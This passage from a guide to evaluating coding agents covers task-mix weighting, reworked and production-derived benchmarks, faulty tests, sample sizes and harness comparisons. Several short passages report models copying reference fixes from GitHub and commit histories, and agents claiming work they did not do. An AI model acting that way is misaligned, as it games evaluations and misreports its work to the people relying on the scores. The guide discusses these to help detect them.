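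Reweighting can't add missing tasks. All six indexes include AA-Briefcase, which has four business scenarios. In the legal index, it counts as a test of managing legal matters and drafting documents, but raising its weight from 15% to 25% doesn't make those scenarios any more like a law firm's work. The weights also describe what people in a field do, which may differ from the work they give to an agent.

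These indexes are of little help to a team whose tickets ask for small changes, such as adding a --json flag. Only the Engineering index includes coding tests, which have 15% of its weight and consist of large changes and hard terminal tasks. If 60% of a team's work has no matching benchmark, scaling the weights for the other 40% up to 100% would hide the largest gap. It is more honest to report the score for the covered part and say that it covers 40% of the work.

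### Transforming public tasks

Slinko and colleagues propose reworking existing benchmarks with a method called SWE-TaskFlow, which keeps a task's code, requested change and tests but changes the conversation in which the agent receives the task. They applied it to SWE-bench Pro in two ways.

First, a language model split each request into three messages. The --json ticket might become "add a --json flag to the export command", then "the output must match this schema", then "use the same date format as the CSV export". The three messages together had to contain every original requirement and add no new ones. Of the 731 public tasks, 700 passed the checks.

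Second, they added up to three questions about how the project's code works. A model read an earlier agent's solution to the task, then wrote each question, its answer, and a short program to produce evidence for the answer. The researchers kept a question only if its program worked in a clean copy of the project. The pool they drew on covered 255 of the 700 tasks.

#### The alignment score

To measure how close the new conversations are to real ones, Slinko and colleagues compare three distributions: how long the sessions are, which types of request they contain, and which type follows which. For each one, let P be the distribution among real users, Q the distribution in the benchmark and M the average of the two. The similarity is:

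S = 1 − [KL(P, M) + KL(Q, M)] ÷ 2

KL(P, M) is the sum of p × log₂(p ÷ m) over all the categories, where p and m are a category's shares in P and M. Suppose 60% of users' requests are features and 40% are questions, while the benchmark has only features. Then M is 80% features and 20% questions, and:

- KL(P, M) = 0.6 × log₂(0.6 ÷ 0.8) + 0.4 × log₂(0.4 ÷ 0.2) = 0.15
- KL(Q, M) = 1 × log₂(1 ÷ 0.8) = 0.32
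- S = 1 − (0.15 + 0.32) ÷ 2 = 0.76

A similarity of 1 means the two distributions are identical, and 0 means they have nothing in common. The TaskFlow Alignment Score combines the similarities for length (L), type (T) and transitions (R):

TFAS = 100 × (S_L × S_T × S_R)^(1/3)

Similarities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 multiply to 0.27, which has a cube root of 0.646, so the score is 64.6. An ordinary average would give 66.7. Multiplying lowers the score more than averaging does when one component is weak, and a single zero makes the score zero. The original SWE-bench Pro tasks score zero against the long JetBrains sessions because every task has one message and every long session has at least three.

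The reworked versions come much closer (with the similarities shown as percentages):

| Version | Length | Types | Transitions | TFAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split into three messages | 49.1 | 74.0 | 58.2 | 59.6 |
| Split, with questions at random positions | 83.9 | 81.5 | 67.0 | 77.1 |
| Split, with questions chosen and placed to maximise the score | 84.0 | 81.5 | 68.8 | 77.8 |

Almost all of the improvement comes from adding questions. A company that copied the method could place the questions at random and lose less than a point.

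A suite can score fairly high on type similarity and still have important gaps. Slinko and colleagues reached 81.5 although they had no way to generate and check tasks for planning, code review, refactoring or running commands. The list of missing types is therefore worth reading alongside the score.

#### What the pilot found

The researchers ran four models three times each on the 700 tasks, with the original requests and with the split ones. Splitting the requests roughly doubled the cost of running the agents. Resolve rates rose for some models and fell for others, but most of these changes were no larger than the variation between repeated runs.

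So the pilot gives a good reason to split requests when estimating costs, but little reason to do so when comparing the models' success rates. A company whose developers reveal their requirements in stages could pay twice what it would estimate from a single-message benchmark. The four models also answered between 69.8% and 83.0% of the added questions correctly, a result the original tasks couldn't provide.

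The fixed messages make every run repeatable, but they don't change in response to what the agent does. If the agent puts the --json flag on the wrong command, a real developer would complain, but the script moves on to the schema. Benchmarks with simulated users can test how an agent handles complaints, but two runs of the same task may contain different conversations.

Transformed tasks also keep the old projects, including any broken tests and any solutions that models have memorised. Splitting a request into several messages doesn't make the task smaller either. If the original task was a 120-line change to a public project, the split version still requires that change.

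### Building tasks from production

Meta's engineers work in a single enormous codebase, much of it in a programming language called Hack that Meta developed itself. Public benchmarks, most of them in Python, say little about such work. Meta could compare models by giving them to different groups of developers, but that takes weeks and may leave some of them with a worse tool. Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues (2026), in *REAP*, describe an automated pipeline that turns Meta developers' sessions with a coding assistant into benchmark tasks:

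1. Collect sessions in which a developer made one request and the team later merged the resulting change. Drop changes that came from more than one session.
2. Drop automatic template messages and requests that mention the merged change by its number, since the agent could look up the answer. Then have a language model sort the remaining requests into 17 types, and drop the types that tests can't check.
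3. Reverse the merged change in today's code and leave everything else as it is. Drop the task if later changes get in the way.
4. Ask the build system for tests that the change is likely to affect.
5. Have an agent read the tests and keep only those that depend on the changed code.
6. Run each remaining test three times without the change. Keep it if the third run fails for a reason other than a known infrastructure problem.

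The third step is unusual, since most benchmarks go back to an old version of the code. Meta can't easily do that because its search tools cover only recent code and its compilers expire, some after 30 days. For the same reason, the tasks stop working after a while, so the pipeline has to produce new ones regularly. Checking each batch by hand would take too long.

The sixth step guards against false failures. In Meta's system, a test's first runs often fail because the test machine isn't ready. An earlier version of the pipeline ran every test once before checking its relevance, so it accepted some tests that had failed for unrelated reasons. During evaluation, those tests passed even if an agent had done nothing, which inflated the scores. Checking relevance first fixed much of this and yielded 132 tasks instead of 108.

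Two of the researchers checked samples of the automated decisions. The model's decision on whether a request was testable matched their final judgement in 87 of 100 cases. Before discussion, the two researchers had agreed with each other in 85% of cases. When the model was wrong, it mostly discarded usable requests, which makes the benchmark smaller but does less harm than letting in bad ones.

#### The Harvest benchmark

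The pipeline reduced tens of thousands of merged changes to the 132 tasks in a benchmark called Harvest. The median solution changes 39 lines in two files, almost exactly the size of the --json ticket. Refactoring and new features are the most common task types, and no type accounts for more than a quarter of the total. Each agent receives the developer's own words, including references to internal tools that an outsider wouldn't understand.

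Five models solved between 42.9% and 58.2% of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored within about a point of each other, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were clearly behind. Jha and colleagues conclude that only the gap between these two groups is reliable. Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 were also the oldest of the five, so Meta would probably have reached the same shortlist from public rankings.

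The comparison of harnesses was more useful. Meta tested a basic harness and an advanced one with about three times as many tools. It also tried giving the agent context files, in which developers describe their project's conventions and build system. The advanced harness did better in every configuration. Context files raised the basic harness's solve rate by 6.4 points but made runs about 32% slower. They didn't help the advanced harness and may have hurt it slightly.

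Meta could not have learned this from a public benchmark, because the files describe Meta's own code. Even a company that is happy with its model may therefore find a private suite worth building, because the suite can also test the tools and instructions around the model.

#### What the filters exclude

Harvest leaves out changes to documentation or appearance, requests to write tests, and debugging that takes several messages. The filters also remove vague requests, so the remaining tasks are probably better specified than Meta's typical ones. Even some testable work is hard to include. For example, deleting unused code rarely makes a failing test pass, and the relevance check kept only about 60% of such tasks.

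Every task also comes from a session that ended in a merged change, so the benchmark leaves out jobs the developer abandoned. A company could add some of these by hand, using the solution a developer eventually wrote without the agent.

### Covering work that tests can't check

Lu and colleagues built AlphaEval for professional work such as choosing job candidates, writing investment reports and analysing insurance rules. Its 94 tasks come from seven companies. They used four stages:

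1. Find companies that can supply real tasks and experts to help grade them.
2. Watch how the companies work, choose a part of the process that can stand alone as a task, and agree on a correct or acceptable result.
3. Package the instructions, input files and scoring method in a common format.
4. Run agents on the tasks and revise the scoring with the company.

The second stage took about a month per company, with meetings at least weekly. One company first described its task as converting Word documents to JSON, but the agent actually had to identify the phases of a clinical trial, extract rules from the text, map them to form fields and check them against each other. A benchmark based on the original description would have tested file conversion instead.

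Several partner companies also raised their standards as agents improved during the project. Scores from different months are comparable only if they come from the same scoring rules, so a company that introduces new rules should keep the old ones and rerun them as well.

It can also be difficult to establish the correct answer to score against. In one task the agent reads 24 CVs and selects six candidates, and its score depends on how well its choices match the people the company interviewed. The best of 14 agent setups averaged only 38.9 out of 100 on the hiring tasks. Some of the disagreements may come from the company's mistakes, and an agent that copied those mistakes would score better than one with sounder judgement.

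### CursorBench and the limits of private suites

Cursor builds CursorBench from the work of its own engineers. According to *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?* (2026), a tool called Cursor Blame traces committed code back to the request that produced it, which gives Cursor pairs of requests and solutions to clean up. Epoch AI says the tasks include bug finding, refactoring, planning, code review and questions about a codebase.

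The requests are short but require large changes. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives a median of 390 characters per request and 181 changed lines per solution, compared with 7 to 10 lines for two versions of SWE-bench. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* describes one task in which the developer pastes an error report and adds only the word "fix", and another in which the developer blames the wrong module and the agent has to notice the mistake.

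Cursor also separately tests qualities that a correct code change doesn't reveal. One test checks whether an agent leaves the code alone when the developer has only asked a question. Others cover code quality, following instructions, handling vague requests and responding to interruptions. A company could copy this idea with little effort, since a dozen questions would show whether an agent tends to edit files without being asked.

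CursorBench and Harvest both come from real sessions, yet the median change in CursorBench is more than four times as large as in Harvest. The two companies' employees do different work, and the companies select tasks differently. By the third version of CursorBench, Cursor had more than doubled the typical task size, partly to keep up with what agents could do. A team that handles tickets such as adding a `--json` flag would find Harvest's tasks much more relevant, even though both benchmarks could fairly be called realistic.

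Cursor says that public scores often correlate only loosely with how useful a model is in practice. Its own results show fairly close agreement on the order of models, though. These are six of the ten models in the report:

| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 59.1 | 74.8 | 64.8 |
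| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2 | 75.8 | 58.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 48.4 | 73.8 | 52.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0 | 65.1 | 47.3 |

Across all ten, the rank correlation between CursorBench and each of the other two benchmarks is about 0.87, but the gaps between models differ much more. Claude Opus 4.5 is three points behind GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench Multilingual and more than 15 behind on CursorBench. A buyer using the public score would have known which model was better but underestimated the difference on Cursor's kind of work.

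Composer 2, Cursor's own model, ranks second on CursorBench and fifth on SWE-bench Multilingual. Cursor trained it in its own harness on tasks that resemble its users' sessions. The model may be better at that work, or it may have learned habits that suit the benchmark. Outsiders can't tell which, because Cursor doesn't publish the tasks.

*Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026) makes this objection to suites like CursorBench, arguing that nobody outside the vendor can inspect the mix of tasks, rule out a bias towards the vendor's own agent or check whether the results apply to other users. Secrecy also doesn't always prevent contamination. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes CursorBench as completely free of contamination, but LLM Reference (2026) notes that Cursor has since attached a warning to Grok 4.5's results because of an advantage in the model's training data.

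Tencent's alternative is to write new tasks whose mix matches its usage statistics, without using any customer's request, and then publish the full suite. The coding part has 80 tasks, written as short requests from developers, product managers, testers and others. Anyone can run the tasks and read the tests, but the usage statistics remain internal, so outsiders have to trust that the mix is realistic. Publication also means future models may train on the answers.

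A company that builds a suite only for its own use can accept most of these limits, because it can read the tasks and isn't using the scores to promote a product. The audit problem matters more when a vendor uses private scores to sell a model.

### Refreshing the suite

A suite goes out of date when the code changes, models learn the answers, or people start giving the agent different work. Replacing all the tasks at once would make new scores impossible to compare with old ones. Jha and colleagues suggest keeping some tasks from one version to the next, and they run every candidate on the same version.

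A company choosing replacement tasks should sample its recent work, including tickets its agent already completes. The company will then notice if the agent starts failing those tickets after a switch to a cheaper model or a new harness.

A company also doesn't have to base its final decision on a suite alone. Cursor used recorded traffic to discard weak versions of its Router, then tested the rest on live users. A company can do the same on a small scale by giving one team the model that scored best for two weeks before everyone switches.

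### A worked example

Suppose 60% of a team's jobs are small tickets like the --json one, 25% are questions about code and 15% are features that touch several files. The team wants to choose between models A and B and has time to prepare 100 tasks:

| Group | Share of jobs | Tasks | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small tickets | 60% | 50 | The team's own completed tickets |
| Questions about code | 25% | 25 | Questions released with SWE-TaskFlow |
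| Multi-file features | 15% | 25 | SWE-bench Pro, after a check for faulty tests |

The features get 25 tasks because 15 would give a very rough result. The extra tasks don't give features too much influence, since the team applies the weights afterwards. The public tasks involve other people's code, and models may have seen some of the answers, but using them lets the team spend its time on the largest gap.

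It runs the public tasks first. Both models answer 20 of the 25 questions, but A completes 15 of the 25 features and B completes 10. A's 20-point lead on features puts it 0.15 × 20 = 3 points ahead overall. B would overtake A if it led by more than 3 ÷ 0.6 = 5 points on tickets. That is quite possible, so the tickets are worth preparing.

The team draws tickets at random from the past three months, to avoid choosing only the memorable ones. For each ticket, it restores the code to its earlier state and keeps the tests that came with the change. It then runs the tests on the restored code, where they should fail, and again with the original solution, where they should pass. Tencent's benchmark has a similar entry check, which catches tests that would pass an agent for doing nothing and tests that would fail a correct answer. Tickets that tests can't check, such as rewriting a help page, go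 to a reviewer who doesn't know which model did the work.

The results look like this:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Small tickets | 42 of 50 (84%) | 47 of 50 (94%) |
| Questions about code | 20 of 25 (80%) | 20 of 25 (80%) |
| Multi-file features | 15 of 25 (60%) | 10 of 25 (40%) |
| All tasks, unweighted | 77% | 77% |
| The team's weights | 79.4% | 82.4% |
| A public suite's weights | 66.7% | 53.3% |

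For model B, the team's weights give 0.60 × 94 + 0.25 × 80 + 0.15 × 40 = 82.4. The last row follows the weighting in Artificial Analysis' Coding Agent Index, with a third on questions and two thirds on large changes and hard terminal tasks, both represented here by the multi-file features. Model A leads by 13 points under the public suite's weights, but B leads by three under the team's. B's lead on 100 tasks could be chance, but the team can be fairly confident that A's 13-point lead doesn't apply to its own work.

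The severity of each kind of failure may change the decision again. In 100 typical jobs, B would fail six fewer tickets than A but three more features. A is the better choice if a failed feature is more than twice as serious as a failed ticket. For example, if a failed ticket takes ten minutes to fix and a failed feature takes two hours, choosing A adds one hour of work on tickets but saves six hours on features.

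The team could also send features to A and everything else to B, which would complete 0.60 × 94 + 0.25 × 80 + 0.15 × 60 = 85.4% of jobs, more than either model alone. The team would need to know which jobs are features before they start, which is easy if it already labels its tickets.

The team keeps five stress tests separate from the 100 tasks. One is the customer export whose ticket doesn't mention passwords. If either model includes passwords in the export, the team will want a person to review every change that touches customer data, whatever the overall scores.

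Three months later, the team replaces its ten oldest tickets and counts its jobs again. Suppose tickets have fallen to 40% of the work and features have risen to 35%. Before running any new tests, the team can apply the new weights to the old results, which now put A ahead by 74.6% to 71.6%.

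## Grading the runs and judging how far to trust the result

In the worked example, model B failed three of the team's 50 tickets. If the tests for those three tickets rejected correct code, B made no mistakes. If the tests are too weak, B may have failed more than three. The team therefore needs to check its tests before relying on either model's score.

### Faulty tests

OpenAI has audited two of the best-known coding benchmarks and withdrawn its support for both. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers reviewed 138 tasks that the company's o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 runs, and found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). Those 82 tasks make up about 16% of SWE-bench Verified, and the true share of faulty tasks may be higher because the audit left out the tasks that o3 solved reliably.

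In July 2026 the company reported on SWE-bench Pro, which it had recommended as the replacement. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that an automated filter picked out 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review. AI investigators working with a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and a separate group of engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated the share at about 30% and retracted its recommendation. The faults were mainly of four types, which the --json ticket can illustrate:

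| Fault | What goes wrong | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The tests require a detail of the implementation that the prompt doesn't mention | A test calls a helper function named write_json |
| Underspecified prompt | The prompt omits a requirement that the agent can't reasonably infer | The ticket has no schema, but the tests check one |
| Low-coverage tests | The tests check too little, so incomplete work passes | A test checks only that the command accepts the flag |
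| Misleading prompt | The prompt contradicts the tests | The ticket asks for dates as text, but the tests expect numbers |

In one real task, the prompt showed table-of-contents entries with one space before a vertical bar, but the hidden tests required two, so an agent that followed the prompt exactly would fail.

*SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a separate audit of the whole set that found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. This is lower than OpenAI's figure, probably in part because the audit didn't count tests that are too weak.

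Models can still pass broken tasks. The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro had reached 80.3% by the time of the audit. If 34.1% of the tasks are broken, as the engineers judged, then at least 14.4% of the benchmark consists of broken tasks that the top-scoring model passed. Low coverage was the main fault in only 9.4%, so weak tests can't explain all of those passes. Some were probably lucky guesses, and others may have come from memory, since a model that has seen the answer can pass even a strict test. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called edit_only that the task description didn't specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the name from the project's release notes.

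### Whether strict tests change the ranking

If strict tests cost every model the same number of tasks, they would lower the scores without changing the order. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, checked this on SWE-bench Verified:

1. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol read each task's description and tests, and judged whether every reasonable fix would pass. A task counted as too strict only if both models judged it so. On tasks whose status was already known, this rule caught 89% of the strict ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones.
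2. Claude Opus 5.5 loosened the tests of the flagged tasks. The new tests still had to fail the unrepaired code and pass the original fix.
3. The researchers took the code changes that the top 30 submissions had made on these tasks, kept the 2,186 that had failed only the tests of the new behaviour, and graded them again.

The two models flagged 23% of the benchmark's tasks, and 61% of the changes that had failed passed the loosened tests. But loosening any test lets more code through. When the researchers forced Claude to loosen tests that neither model had flagged, 29% of the changes that had failed passed.

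Counting all the newly passing changes as successes would add between 33 and 60 tasks to each submission's score and change the rank of 28 of the 30 submissions. But the gains differ by at most 27 tasks out of 500, or 5.4 percentage points, so any two submissions further apart than that would stay in the same order. Strict tests are therefore mainly a problem for comparing submissions with similar scores.

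Even these gains are upper limits, since a change that passes a loosened test may still be wrong. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) gives a much lower estimate. Project maintainers reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, spread over 27 tasks, and found a valid change for only one of the 27. With so few tasks, the true rate could be as high as 19%. The maintainers may also have rejected working code for its style, in which case the tests wrongly failed more changes than the review found.

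When a test requires a detail that the ticket omits, a company can either loosen the test or add the detail to the ticket. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a repaired version of the benchmark, leaves the tests unchanged and corrects the instructions. A blind reimplementation then checks that the new instructions are sufficient. When the missing detail is a name, *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) considers giving the agent only the function's declaration, without describing how the function should work. For a private suite, the choice should depend on the team's real tickets. If they never name helper functions, adding the names would make the test easier than the job, so it is better to loosen the test.

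The strongest systems now fail fewer than 1% of the tasks in the repaired benchmark. Clearer instructions and newer models both helped, but faults in the original benchmark probably caused much of its remaining apparent difficulty. Smaller, cheaper and open-weight systems score between 87.2% and 97.5%. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* recommends keeping such a suite as a regression test, because a failure on a task that every recent system solves is worth investigating. It also recommends using strong agents to find bad tasks, since reviewing the agents' failures exposed 39 faulty tasks that an earlier audit had missed. The team could start by reading the tickets that both A and B failed.

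### Copied answers and broken graders

Even good tests don't show whether an agent wrote the code or found it elsewhere. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) first let their agents use the web, and the DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the original fix from GitHub in 71% of attempts. The researchers discarded those runs and cut off network access. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro after some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

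The team in the worked example has the same problem. It restored its code to an earlier state for each ticket, but the project's history may still contain the finished work. The team should block the network and delete the later commits. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks* describes another safeguard. An attempt on FrontierCode that would have passed scores zero if it broke the integrity rules, and the company publishes how often this happens.

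Graders for office work can have bugs. For example, a grader that reads only the agent's final message may pass an agent that claimed to update a customer record but didn't. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately put faults into graders to test whether a set of checks would detect them. The checks missed one fault on all three of the graders' targets. The faulty grader hid an error in its own code, and the check recorded the case as "not applicable". Anyone running a suite should therefore count the cases with no verdict and find out why.

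### Whether passing code is usable

Code can pass sound tests and still need a lot of work. In METR's 2025 comparison of test results with human review, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests in 38% of its attempts. METR staff read 15 of its changes and found none they could merge as they were. The four that passed the tests needed an estimated 26 minutes of further work each, about a third of the average time the original developers spent on a task.

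METR's 2026 study was larger and used real maintainers. Four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 265 test-passing changes written by five models, along with 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change. They accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, so METR divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model with a 34% acceptance rate, for example, gets an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, acceptance rates averaged 24 percentage points below the test scores, and maintainers would have turned down about half of the changes that passed the tests.

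Many rejections were for code quality, but some rejected changes broke other code or didn't fix the reported problem, which the tests should have caught. The gap also affected comparisons between models. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on 60 of 95 tasks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 51, but the share of changes that maintainers would merge hardly rose. GPT-5 passed on 61, but its code quality was much worse than that of Anthropic's models.

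The agents had only one attempt and couldn't respond to a reviewer. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the size of the gap may be out of date.

FrontierCode's merge criteria cover several of these problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, they include clean builds, style and the project's conventions as well as correct behaviour. FrontierCode's tasks are also larger than those in older benchmarks, so the stricter standard may not explain the whole gap in scores. Separating the two effects requires grading the same changes under both the stricter and the looser standard, as METR did.

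A team can do this with little effort for small tickets. It could mix 20 of the agent's changes that passed the tests with 10 that colleagues wrote, remove the names, and give them all to a reviewer. If the reviewer rejects 3 of the 10 human changes, a similar rejection rate for the agent is no cause for alarm.

ExpertCrowd-SWE gives partial credit by assigning each criterion a weight, with the weights for a task adding up to 1. A change that misses an essential criterion can't earn full credit, and one that breaks a basic condition, such as leaving the project's existing tests alone, scores zero. Pigott chose partial credit because four of the models earned full credit in only 1.0% to 3.8% of their runs, so they would have been hard to tell apart by full credit alone. But the share of runs with full credit is more useful to a company that wants to know how many tickets it can leave to the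 agent, since someone still has to finish a ticket that scored 0.8.

### How many tasks a comparison needs

With n tasks and a success rate of p, the usual 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

If an agent succeeds on 80% of 100 tasks, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.16 ÷ 100) = 0.078, or about eight points either way. The agent's true success rate on tasks of this kind could easily be 73% or 87%.

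The difference between two models' scores carries the uncertainty of both. If each model attempts its own random sample of n tasks and succeeds on about 80%, the margin of error on the difference is 1.96 × √(2 × 0.16 ÷ n), which falls to five points at about 490 tasks each. Even then, a true five-point lead would show up as statistically significant only about half the time, because chance makes the measured lead smaller than five points as often as larger. To detect the lead four times out of five, an evaluator needs about 1,000 tasks per model.

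Running both models on the same tasks helps considerably. A ticket that both complete, or both fail, says nothing about which is better, so only the tickets with different results add to the uncertainty. If d is the share of those tickets and g is the gap between the models, the margin becomes 1.96 × √((d − g²) ÷ n). For a five-point gap:

| Design | Tasks for a five-point margin | Tasks to detect the gap four times in five |
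|---|---|---|
| Separate samples, both near 80% | 490 per model | 1,000 per model |
| Same tasks, different results on 20% | 300 | 620 |
| Same tasks, different results on 13% | 200 | 400 |

These figures are close to those of Liu and Han, who calculate that 445 shared tasks would detect a difference of about five points 80% of the time, and that 45 tasks would detect a difference of 12 points only half the time.

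The team's result looks weak by this standard. Model B led by three points under the team's weights, but the margin of error on that difference is about ten points if we treat the samples as independent. On the tickets alone, B completed 47 and A completed 42. These totals would favor B most clearly if B completed every ticket A did plus five more. But if two equally good models differed on five tickets, one of them would win all five about 2 × (1 ÷ 2)⁵ = 6% of the time, which is just above the usual 5% threshold.

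(The team can still choose B. If two models cost the same and their failures are equally serious, the one that did better is the sensible choice, even if its lead might be luck. Statistical significance matters more when switching is expensive or the leading model costs more.)

Published margins need some care as well. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) gives June results for APEX-Agents, another agent benchmark:

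- Gemini 3.5 Flash: 49.6% ± 3.9
- Claude Fable 5: 45.0% ± 4.1
- Claude Opus 4.8: 42.5% ± 4.0

If these are independent 95% margins, the margin on Gemini's 4.6-point lead over Fable is √(3.9² + 4.1²) = 5.7 points, so the lead could be chance. Gemini's 7.1-point lead over Opus has a margin of 5.6 points, so it is statistically significant even though the two models' ranges overlap.

A small set of stress tests gives even less certainty. If model B passes all five of the team's stress tests, it could still be unreliable, since an agent that fails 45% of such tasks would pass all five about one time in twenty.

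### Running each task more than once

Agents don't give the same result every time. Liu and Han cite a study in which ten runs of one unchanged setup on SWE-bench Verified differed by up to six points. Averaging several runs reduces the effect of this variation, but it doesn't make up for having too few tasks.

Kryukov and Petrov (2026) tested models three times each on 21 tasks in Rails, a framework for building websites. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 each succeeded in 58 of 63 runs, and Claude Fable 5 succeeded in 57. If the three runs of a task varied as much as runs of three separate tasks, the margin of error on a score of 58 would be about seven percentage points. If the three runs always gave the same result, there would effectively be only 21 observations, and the margin would be about 12 points. Either way, one extra success is too small a difference to separate the models.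 They differed more clearly in cost, with all 63 runs costing $75 for Fable 5.1, $120 for Opus 5 and $146 for Fable 5.

Repeated runs also show how consistent an agent is, which a single run of each task can't. An agent that averages 90% might have a 90% chance of success on every try at every task, in which case its chance of succeeding on a task five times in a row (its pass^5) is 0.9⁵ = 59%. Or it might always succeed on 90% of the tasks and always fail on the other 10%, in which case its pass^5 is 90%.

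In the Rails results, Fable 5.1 failed five runs. It passed 20 of the 21 tasks at least once, so three of the failures were on the one task it never passed, and the other two were on one or two other tasks. It therefore passed 18 or 19 tasks (86% to 90%) all three times. If failures had been independent at the same average rate, the expected share would have been 78%.

The right measure depends on the job. Each --json ticket arrives once, so the average success rate on one try predicts how many the agent will complete. An agent that prepares the same invoice report every night needs a high pass^k, because people soon stop trusting a report that is wrong one night in ten.

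### Same-model comparisons of harnesses

The harness can change an agent's score and what it costs to run, but many published comparisons overstate its effect because they run each pairing of model and harness only once. Liu and Han ran seven models in three harnesses: Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, whose only tool is a command line. On the 45 tasks in SWE-bench Verified with the longest estimated times, switching harnesses changed the result on a median of 13% of tasks, the same share as rerunning the agent with nothing changed.

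The average difference between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent was also tiny, at 0.2 points across four models on a larger set of tasks. Some combinations did behave differently, though:

| Model | Tasks | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 391 | 95% | 93% | 93% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 445 | 78% | 79% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 445 | 83% | 82% | 84% |
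| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 45 hardest | 52% | 46% | 60% |

OpenCode was the worst harness for the Qwen model and the best for DeepSeek on hard tasks. With Qwen, the gap was linked to OpenCode not continuing responses that hit the output limit. A company can't assume that the best harness for one model will suit another. Meta also found that context files helped a basic harness but not an advanced one, which is another reason to test the exact combination a company will use.

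Some of the larger differences in other studies have ordinary explanations, such as how fully a harness was connected to the benchmark. In one comparison that Liu and Han cite, five harnesses differed by 27.4 points with the same model, but one of them scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a full one.

The harness also matters more when the model's context window is small. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) gave a model 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and a context window of only 20,480 tokens. The model solved 43 tasks with the full conversation in its context, and 72 when the harness shortened old tool results and responded to repeated or stalled work. Few companies would use a window that small, and a 40-line ticket is less likely to fill a normal one.

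Costs vary more than scores between harnesses. In Liu and Han's study, the most expensive harness cost less than 10% more than the cheapest for some models, but three to four times as much for another. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) cites an extreme case in which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 57.8% in one harness using 3.9 million input tokens, and 52.1% in another using 256.9 million.

A company comparing models should therefore use its own harness throughout and rerun at least one combination unchanged, to see how much the score varies between identical runs. *Harness or Model?* (2026) adds another useful control, an automatic check before each scored phase that the provider is serving the expected model. Its researchers later found a defect in their cost records, so it's worth comparing the harness's token counts with the provider's bill. Gorinova and colleagues want leaderboards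 to require the harness, environment and dataset versions alongside the model's name. A team that records the same details can tell whether next year's score changed because of the model.

### Checks after deployment

Once a model is in use, a company can measure its results on real work. The most convincing method is an A/B test, which assigns developers or tickets at random to the old model or the new one. Random assignment matters because enthusiasts tend to switch first and may get better results with any model.

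An A/B test can measure things that a suite can't, such as how long people take. In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial and found that experienced open-source developers were slower with AI than without it. METR found this surprising because the best models at the time could complete 40–52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified. The result may well be different with today's agents, but a benchmark score still leaves out the time people spend explaining a task, waiting and fixing the output.

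This method takes so much data that most teams can use it to detect only large differences. With a merge rate as high as the one in Hua's study, a company would need about 8,000 changes per group to detect a one-percentage-point difference four times in five, and more if each developer's changes resemble one another. Developers may also give a better model harder tickets, so its success rate can fall even though it is doing more for them. Assigning tickets at random avoids this, as long as developers write each ticket before they know which model will get it.

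The acceptance rate, the share of an agent's changes that people merge, is easier to collect, but it depends heavily on who decides what to merge. The developers in Hua's study mostly merged their own changes, while the maintainers in the study that Gorinova and colleagues cite turned down many more. A high rate may mean good code or careless review. A merged change also counts as a success even if a developer rewrote most of it first, so a company should record how much people edit the agent's work before merging it.

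The revert rate, the share of merged changes that someone later undoes, can expose faults the reviewer missed, but reverts are usually rare and slow to accumulate. If 2% of the old model's changes are reverted and 3% of the new model's, a company needs about 3,800 changes from each model to detect the increase reliably. Developers also repair many faults with a new change instead of undoing the old one, and they sometimes revert good code because plans have changed. Counting follow-up changes to the same lines catches some of the repairs but also includes ordinary development.

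A serious mistake can pass all of these checks if nobody notices it. For example, the agent might include password data when it writes the customer export. It finishes quickly, the file matches the schema, and the reviewer accepts the change. Nobody reverts it until someone opens an exported file and sees the passwords.
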